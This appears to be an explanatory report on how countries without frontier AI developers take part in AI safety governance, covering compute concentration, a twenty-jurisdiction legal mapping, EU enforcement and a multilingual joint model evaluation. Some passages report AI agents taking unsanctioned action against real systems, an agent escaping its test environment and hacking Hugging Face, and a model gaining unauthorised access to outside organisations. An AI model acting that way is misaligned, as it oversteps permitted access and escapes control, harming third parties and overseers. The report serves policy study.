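# How smaller AI-developing and AI-adopting countries take part in international AI safety governance

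## The states without frontier developers, and why AI governance involves them

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable AI models. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but those two countries control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). International AI safety governance consists of the laws, tests, agreements and institutions that governments use to try to limit the gravest risks of the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Most countries have no companies that build such models, but they still take part by passing laws, testing models, hosting talks and, in a few cases, making parts that the developers cannot do without.

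### Disputed terms

General-purpose AI, or GPAI, is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the base for many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its builder is a frontier developer. Because "at or near" is imprecise, lawmakers use numerical thresholds based on the computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of that. Training compute is a rough measure of capability, and outsiders increasingly have to estimate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their largest systems.

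A non-frontier state is any state that hosts no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies California's threshold of 10^26 operations to companies headquartered in each country, as of 30 July 2026. The borderline cases are France and Canada, where Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively, train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Mistral could one day pass 10^26 operations while falling further behind the leading developers, and France would then host a frontier developer under the statute but not in the ordinary sense.

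"Middle power" is harder to define. Scholars of international relations have sorted states by military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international bodies and even how governments describe themselves, without agreeing on a definition. Writers on AI borrowed the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They instead define middle powers as states that have no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy models. When they scored their jurisdictions on economic, diplomatic and technical weight, the results ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap between adjacent scores wider than 0.55, so there is no natural cutoff.

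Others define middle powers more narrowly. The funder behind Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is thinking of ten countries in Europe, North America, East Asia and Oceania, plus blocs like the EU, but has no fixed list. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also uses the term "non-great powers". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) prefers "technological swing states", on the theory that their influence comes from not committing fully to either AI superpower. For most purposes, a middle power can be defined as a non-frontier state with enough market, technical or diplomatic influence to affect how people use AI or how governments regulate it. An adopting country is a non-frontier state that mainly uses models built elsewhere. Kenya can reasonably count as both a middle power and an adopting country.

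### How concentrated AI development is

Researchers can count compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, more directly than any other input. They usually measure it in equivalents of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides the most recent shares of compute, drawing on customs records. Stanford HAI tracks private investment in AI companies, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, tracks the narrower category of venture capital.

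| Measure | Period | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by where it ended up | since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9bn (83%) | $12.4bn (4%) | $46.4bn (13%) | Stanford HAI |
| Venture capital in AI firms | 2025 | 75% | 5% | EU 6%, UK 5% | OECD |
| Notable new AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |

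The American share of compute is growing. The United States accounted for 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful.

An American firm can own the chips in a German or Malaysian data centre, so even the 18% located "elsewhere" may overstate how much compute non-frontier states control. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only a marginal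 part in AI computing clusters.

Private investment figures understate China's AI funding because they leave out money the government invests through state funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Public money adds far less to the European figures, since governments there awarded only about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. Figures for 2026 are less complete. A venture-capital newsletter by Dominguez (2026), *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in American deals in the first nine months, or about $427 billion. That is more than twice the OECD's American total for all of 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same deals.

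The database's curators decide which models are "notable", which does not mean "frontier", and they add some models retrospectively. South Korea's science ministry now counts eight Korean models for 2025 instead of five, with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The ranking of the countries has not changed.

### What the other states hold

Some non-frontier states, including France, Canada and South Korea, train their own general models. South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than all of Europe. A domestic developer gives a government engineers to consult, a fallback if it loses access to foreign models, and at least one company whose training it can regulate, but it does not make the country independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the French developer Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft as an investor and customer. Japan's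 Noetra project to build models for robots plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

Other states supply what frontier developers need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Chipmakers depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The machines for advanced AI chips come from the Dutch firm ASML. South Korea is a leader in the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest source of the raw material.

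Britain's asset is its skill in testing AI models. It set up the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and other countries copied the idea. In July 2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, published an account of nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Testing skill probably gives a government less leverage than control over lithography machines does, because a developer can release a model without British testing but can't get the chips it needs without lithography.

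How much power any of this gives these governments is unclear. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where firms are headquartered from where they produce across 47 countries and territories. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts production for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnam hosts production for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site gives the government control. American rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so the US government may have a say over another country's strongest source of leverage.

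Countries may be able to use this leverage only once. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu still thinks small coalitions can turn scattered strengths into bargaining power. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea make the mutual dependence visible but never use it as a threat. The 2019 episode supports the Brookings view, although it involved a few products and two neighbours with a long history of disputes.

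Adopting countries such as Kenya and Malaysia hold fewer chokepoints, but they do have users, regulators, ports and votes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* adds submarine cables, data centres and a voice in standards bodies as possible sources of influence. A country can also be more exposed to generative AI models than the country that makes them. By Stanford HAI's figures, generative AI had reached 61% of the population in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th.

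### Why governance draws them in

The most obvious reason is that harm crosses borders. Training determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can generate it, and the images can then appear wherever the model is available. Police in Nairobi can pursue the user, but the developer made those choices on another continent. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that middle powers were worried about their defences after the latest jump in capability.

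These states also control markets. Access to European customers has changed how large American technology companies behave, and governments would like to influence AI companies the same way, but this may not work. European data-protection law forced companies to rebuild their data systems, after which they had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving full risk assessments to Europeans and the bare minimum to everyone else. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that tailoring a model to each market would cost more than applying the measures worldwide. Schwab and colleagues record both positions. A rule's effect abroad seems to depend on what it requires, because companies can limit paperwork to one market but generally apply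 changes to the model everywhere.

Rules are also easier to evade when they leave countries out. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but the restriction's effectiveness depends on customs controls in third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it, since trade statistics often disagree for more ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by all routes by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Any future agreement to limit or monitor compute would also depend on controls at ports and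 warehouses in third countries.

Involving these states also matters for legitimacy. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, document how international AI governance sidelines the priorities of the global majority, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. People can object to this on principle, because the rules will affect lives in countries that had no say in them. They can also object on practical grounds, because a government with few officials to spare has less reason to assign them to enforcing a text it did not help write.

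### Access before catastrophe

All of this assumes that these governments want what safety researchers want, and many may not. Much of their AI policy aims at computing power, skills, models that work in local languages, and new industries. Schwab and colleagues remark that for many governments, getting a fair share of the benefits is the more pressing concern. They did not measure this, but other writing is consistent with it. Brookings worries about dependence in industry, defence, health and culture, and recommends procurement, portable software and choice of supplier. Its main example of the danger is the loss of access in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), likewise warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance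 of AI will make this worse.

Astralis Foundation, which fears engineered pandemics and even human extinction, is offering about $10 million for work on what middle powers can do. The first task on its list is getting these countries to recognise the stakes, which suggests it thinks they don't yet fully do so.

Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation who also advises that funder, goes further. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that domestic rules in these countries never had more than a marginal effect on frontier development and have become counterproductive, because the US government will not accept foreign constraints on its AI companies. He thinks these states should govern the use of models but not their development.

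The two concerns are sometimes compatible. A government that wants reliable hospital software and one that fears a runaway system both need to know how a model behaves under pressure, so both gain from independent testing. The concerns conflict when safety measures would reduce access to AI. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to even a modest joint effort by imposing licence conditions on advanced chips, and a country that runs its public services on an American model will be cautious about supporting a ban on the next one.

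### Pooling and free-riding

Few states without frontier developers can afford large AI projects on their own. Five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, while national AI projects are scattered and in the low billions. States could share the cost of things that each wants but none can sensibly buy alone. Brookings suggests computing infrastructure, large training runs, datasets and testing, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a growing appetite for cooperation among middle powers.

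In a hypothetical case, ten states each value a shared set of safety tests at $3 million. The tests cost $12 million, split equally among the states that pay, so each would owe only $1.2 million if all ten paid. But the results are public, so states that pay nothing benefit too.

| States that pay | Cost to each | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12m | −$9m | $3m |
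| 4 | $3m | 0 | $3m |
| 5 | $2.4m | $0.6m | $3m |
| 9 | $1.33m | $1.67m | $3m |
| 10 | $1.2m | $1.8m | – |

No state gains by paying alone. If all ten pay, they spend $12 million and receive $30 million of value, a net gain of $18 million. Yet each would prefer that the others pay, because a state that drops out while the other nine continue gains $3 million instead of $1.8 million. Benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

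The tests may still go ahead with five payers, because each one is needed. If one left, the remaining four would pay exactly what the tests are worth to them and would have no reason to continue, so the one that left would risk losing its own small gain. A group of five may therefore hold together while the other five benefit without paying. This is one argument for the small coalitions that Liu favours, and a reason to expect them to stay small.

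The countries that pay could also keep the results private and sell them to latecomers. This only partly works for safety, because if a test leads a developer to repair a dangerous model, the repair protects every country where people use the model, including those that never paid.

Unlike the ten states in the example, real states value the tests unequally and also fight over who gets the jobs. Brookings lists disputes within the EU over where to build the computing centres, whose national champion will lead, whose data will be used, and who will pay. When the EU announced its programme for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, in February 2025, it cited a figure of €20 billion. The tender that opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and left private investors to provide the other €20 billion.

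## What twenty jurisdictions require by law

States without frontier developers have written many rules about AI, but few of those rules bind the companies that build the most capable models. The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read laws, regulators' guidance, national strategies and draft bills from twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026. They found 382 provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. Only 85 (22%) are binding rules, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce, and more than half of those come from the European Union and Brazil.

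### How the study worked

The sample was the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa. The researchers wanted a spread of regions and languages they could work in, and they used their national-weight scores to check that the sample ranged from weak states to strong ones. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for other jurisdictions.

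A document entered the study if it defined general-purpose AI, or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at dangers particular to such models. Two dangers always counted. One was loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or shut down a system, and the other was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers admitted 101 documents and sorted the relevant sections into four areas:

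- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to look for harms large enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious accident.
- **Evaluation and verification:** duties to test what a model does, or to check a claim about it.
- **Prohibitions and detection:** bans on particular uses, abilities or results, and any arrangement for noticing a breach.
- **Serious incident reporting:** duties to notify someone after real harm, such as a death or a grave violation of rights. Near misses do not count.

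Schwab and colleagues recorded where countries lack AI rules as well as where they have them. Most inventories of AI policy list only existing rules, so a reader can't tell a country without a rule from a country that nobody checked. For each area, a researcher had to search every class of official source with a fixed set of terms and then show the results to an outside expert. The area was marked as a "confirmed absence" if neither found a rule, and as uncertain if the search was incomplete. South Africa has no rules recorded in any of the four areas, because the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and had nothing else that qualified.

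The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations (92 with the three subnational units the researchers also coded). Some gaps must therefore appear more than once, so the total overstates how many there are.

### What the rules contain

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen in the paper's conclusion, which leaves out subnational rules. Only the EU has binding, economy-wide rules in all four.

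Many governments assign risk assessment to themselves. Public authorities bear 46% of the duties in this area, and Britain accounts for a third of those. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to send the results to a named authority. Under the rest, a company could find a serious danger, document it as required, and keep the findings to itself. Four jurisdictions have put risk assessment into binding law, but only the EU and South Korea apply it to model developers. Brazil's binding duties cover the use of AI by its courts and synthetic material in election campaigns, and Australia's applies to suppliers of internet services.

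Testing has more provisions, 136, but only six are in binding law. Ninety allow the company or agency to assess itself, and most provisions name a kind of test without defining a failing result. Only two documents, the EU's code of practice and a British description of testing methods, mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. That is the most direct way to find out whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and several of them work together through an international network, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

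The study's best-known finding, stated in its abstract, is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. However, its chapter on evaluation lists two such duties, in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The researchers read the Korean texts partly through machine translation, which might explain the discrepancy. The safest conclusion is that the EU has such a duty, South Korea may have one, and none of the other eighteen jurisdictions does.

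Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban an ability and 13 ban a result. A regulator can test for an ability before release but can only catch a forbidden use after somebody has tried it. More than half of the bans (56%) specify no way to detect a breach, and the share is higher among absolute bans (27 of 39). One of the 127 prohibitions covers help with weapons of mass destruction, and none covers offensive hacking ability.

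Governments that share a concern about losing control of AI have not settled on common wording. Emirati ethics guidelines say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks its agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code commits companies not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable. The four share no threshold or trigger that a treaty negotiator could use.

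Incident reporting is the weakest area. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany. An enforceable duty must specify who receives the report, which events trigger it, when it is due and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European, and the third covers AI in Brazilian courts, which must report problems within 72 hours. Nineteen provisions attach no consequence to failing to report. In India this is partly deliberate, since two Indian documents argue that companies will disclose more if they don't fear punishment. No jurisdiction has assigned anyone to combine reports from several developers, so a fault shared by several companies' models could be mistaken for unrelated accidents.

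### Borrowed regulators

About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the dataset existed before these governments gave them responsibility for AI. Using existing bodies has practical advantages because a central bank, for example, already knows the banks it licenses, has a reporting channel, and can issue guidance without waiting for parliament.

A rule can also have more force than its formal status suggests. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Chile, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation that commercial chatbots identify themselves as AI, but later followed it. The 22% figure therefore probably understates how much pressure local companies feel.

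That pressure works because the regulator has an existing relationship with the company. A financial supervisor in Abu Dhabi has none with a developer in San Francisco, and can only govern it indirectly through the banks that buy its model. The old reporting triggers also leave gaps, because a law that requires a report after a data breach or a service outage may not require one when a model gives dangerous advice without causing either.

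### How far to trust the counts

Schwab and colleagues coded texts and did not check whether companies file reports or whether officials read them. They also built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers those categories best, though they tried to allow for this. In a separate check, they removed twelve documents that qualified only because they define generative AI or something similar, and the main pattern held.

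Anthropic's Claude Opus helped extract 471 of the 587 records (about 80%), including 98 from translated texts. A researcher then compared every record with the original. This check is good at catching fabricated or misread provisions but less good at catching omitted ones, so the confirmed absences deserve more caution than the positive findings. Outside experts reviewed every jurisdiction, which reduces the risk of omissions.

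The study excludes defence and national security because governments often don't publish those rules, and researchers can't tell an unpublished rule from the absence of one. This omission matters most for the gravest risks, because some states may restrict AI help with weapons through security laws that the study could not count.

### One model in four markets

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it in the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Nigeria. The table uses the coding by Schwab and colleagues and gives the status of the Korean, Kenyan and Nigerian texts as of 30 July 2026.

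| | EU | South Korea | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Act, 2024 | AI Framework Act, 2025, and decree, 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025 |
| Status | In force and enforceable | In force | In committee | In committee |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26, plus two other tests | None | None |
| Assess systemic risks | Required | Required | Proposed | Proposed |
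| Test the model | Required | Possibly required | Proposed | Proposed |
| Report serious incidents | Required | Not under the AI law; draft rule in consultation | Channel promised in national strategy | No duty found |

**The European Union.** The company has legal obligations long before it reaches the frontier. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Developers of such models must document them and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk. The company may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise, it has four more duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: it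 must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's safety. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that they also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to doing their own evaluations. The Act does not require outside evaluators. Lawyers and analysts disagree about the legal effect of signing. CSET describes signing as creating a presumption that the company complies with the Act. Schwab and colleagues argue that only formal technical standards can create that presumption, and nobody has yet written one for general-purpose models. On their reading, a company can offer the code as evidence in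 its defence, but regulators can reject it.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, inspect models, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover the company's new model.

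The Commission soon began using these powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

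In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links the questions to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The case may therefore settle how far the EU's authority over a developer's work extends, as well as what happened.

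**South Korea.** The duty to assess and manage risks applies only to models that exceed a compute threshold ten times higher than the European one, are state of the art, and pass a test of how severe their effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be classed as carrying systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside the Korean class. The American company's model exceeds the compute threshold, so the company has this duty if the model also meets the other two conditions. The assessments concern infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability. The law does not name catastrophic dangers such as loss of control or weapons.

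South Korea's AI law contains no channel for reporting serious incidents. The financial regulator has asked banks to report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system, but compliance is voluntary and the request does not apply to developers. A draft rule for operators of high-performance AI was open for consultation in summer 2026 and might fill part of the gap.

**Kenya and Nigeria.** Neither country's AI bill had passed by the end of July, so the company owed nothing under either. Both bills would require providers to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Kenya's would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and Nigeria's would have a minister publish a yearly review of compliance. Schwab and colleagues say in one passage that both bills require incident reporting, but their detailed coding lists no such duty for Nigeria and only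 a promise in the national strategy for Kenya.

Brazil and Chile have ambitious bills, and Brazil's has been before the legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. Universities, companies and civil-society groups had opposed a version closely modelled on the EU's Act, and the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill.

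### The Brussels effect

The American company might follow the EU's rules in Kenya anyway. Companies sometimes do this when a market is too valuable to leave and a single strict version of a product costs less than several versions. Scholars call this the *de facto* Brussels effect, and they call it *de jure* when other governments copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted both effects for parts of the AI Act, two years before it became law. They expected the *de facto* effect mainly from large American companies with "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

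Few governments have copied the EU Act so far. A study by CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru was the exception and that Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The mapping supports this for frontier models in particular. Other governments have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none in the mapping has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Switzerland has barely legislated, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the Act's reach beyond EU borders. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which regulators try different rules and learn from one another's results.

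Schwab and colleagues record two positions on what companies will do. Christoph argued in April 2026 that companies can confine their European paperwork to Europe, because training the model is the expensive part and a second, thinner set of documents costs little. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the code changes the model itself and so becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it.

They disagree less than it first appears. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety requirements may eventually force changes to the model, provided the EU specifies them early enough. They still disagree about whether the code mainly requires paperwork or changes to the model.

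The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires some measures that protect people everywhere and some that a company can apply differently in each country. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists possible safety measures that include filtering the training data, making a model's written reasoning open to inspection, and releasing the model in stages. If a company removes dangerous biology papers before training, every customer gets a model trained without them, and the company would have to train another model to undo this. Protecting the model's parameters from theft also protects everyone. Staged release can easily differ by country, because a company can open access in Nairobi before Paris. Safety reporting can differ too, since the full report goes to the AI Office and not to anyone in Kenya, although signatories must also publish a summary.

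Iradukunda's argument is therefore stronger for measures that a company takes during training than for those it takes at release. It also applies only to companies that signed the code, but these include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* None of this proves that the code changed any particular model, since the companies might have filtered the same data for their own reasons or because of California's law.

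Smaller states could use the EU's powers without waiting for companies to change their practices. Iradukunda suggests that a government keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's code, and share it with the AI Office. The AI Office, unlike Kenya, can compel an American developer to open its records. But Brussels would decide whether to use that power, and Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and the methods. The AI Office is also short of resources for its own work.

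### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht aims his criticism of middle-power regulation at the AI safety movement, which he believes has treated these states mainly as a way to influence the United States and China. He argues that although EU law only sets conditions for entering the EU's market, those conditions end up regulating development because companies can't practically build a separate model for Europe. On this point he is closer to Iradukunda than to Christoph. He accepts that the EU's rules could change models but doubts that governments would let them.

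Leicht argues that a foreign rule lasts longest when mid-level officials negotiate it quietly and companies build their systems around it before politicians take notice. European data-protection law had that advantage, but AI rules have lost it because presidents and voters now care about AI and about who regulates American companies. If an EU requirement becomes burdensome, he argues, a developer can ask Washington to threaten retaliation, and European governments have other disputes with Washington to worry about. Leicht concedes that the provisions on general-purpose AI are the least weak parts of the Act, and he calls the code's safety chapter an effective tool. But he expects both to fail if the EU ever has to enforce a burdensome requirement, and he doubts that their transparency requirements add enough to California's to justify the effort.

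Some evidence of this political pressure predates enforcement. CEPA described European leaders calling for a pause in the Act while President Trump, who had revoked the previous administration's safety order, pushed for lighter oversight.

Leicht also thinks the effort does damage. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. At home, advocates appear to be using their country's limited influence on a global cause when voters want jobs and security. Many safety advocates, for example, have hesitated to support European computing capacity. He thinks they feared another entrant in the AI race, and that the sounder objection was that it might be a poor investment. He would rather they helped governments defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, prepare for the loss of wages and tax revenue to American companies, and avoid wars that a sudden shift in power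 might set off. A middle power strengthened in this way might one day influence AI development after all.

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues partly supports him. Most of these governments already do roughly what he recommends, since they regulate how people buy and use AI, not how developers build it. His complaint that governments waste their influence by regulating developers can apply to only a few of the twenty jurisdictions, because only the EU and South Korea have placed binding risk duties on developers. The demanding bills elsewhere have stalled. In Chile, the experts described the obstacles as domestic opposition and a change of government, not American retaliation.

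A survey of legal texts cannot show whether the European rules work, and Leicht wrote before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are slight evidence against his prediction, because the AI Office did confront two of the leading American developers within months. But answering questions costs a developer little, and his prediction concerns measures that cost real money or delay a release. An order to withdraw a model would test it properly.

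Leicht finds government purchasing a more acceptable way to put demands on developers. He distinguishes contracts that require evidence about a product, wherever it comes from, from those that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no protectionist examples in their sample. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires evidence. Companies that want to sell generative AI to the Japanese government must complete test checklists, and officials verify the system before it goes into service and again after a major update to the model. A developer that refuses loses the customer, and Washington would find it harder to object to a buyer asking for test results than to a foreign regulator imposing a fine.

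## The international network for testing AI models

A government that buys AI based on test results, as Japan's now does, needs valid tests. Nine countries and the European Union work on such tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which links the members' public bodies that test advanced AI. These bodies compare methods, write guidance, and have tested models together in languages including French and Telugu. The Network does not make rules and cannot require a company to hand over a model.

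### From safety to measurement

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Officials launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and membership has not changed since. Of these, only the United States hosts frontier developers. A country could join without a dedicated institute, because the founders also admitted "government mandated offices".

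The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four kinds of work for members: sharing research on the risks of advanced AI, developing common ways of testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the results, and involving countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it does not commit any member to a particular test or disclosure.

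The directors met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December. In San Diego they confirmed the new name, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government explained the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, describes a longer-term shift towards more emphasis on comparable, rigorous methods and less on "institutional safety frameworks".

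The network's stated purpose has shifted. In 2024 the members wrote about understanding risks and minimising harm, and since then they have written mostly about trust, adoption and better measurement. The membership and the voluntary basis of the work have stayed the same, and the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes still have "safety" in their names.

It is harder to tell whether the work itself has changed. The members' joint exercises under the old name mostly tested whether models would comply with harmful requests. The first guide they published under the new name mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards. That could reflect new priorities, but automated ability tests are also the easiest to start with, and the members say they may cover other kinds later.

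### A joint test, step by step

In the months before February 2025, every member except the United States took part in the second joint exercise, which tested whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The teams first chose five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. They took 699 English prompts, 251 of them for jailbreaking, from three public test sets, and included some harmless questions.

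Members then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, often by correcting a machine translation. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that the translation software repeatedly produced Mandarin instead. Some prompts also did not fit local law. One involved the copyright in *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so under Canadian law the model had no violation to refuse. Some languages got only part of the prompt set, including Cantonese with 148 prompts and Farsi with 248.

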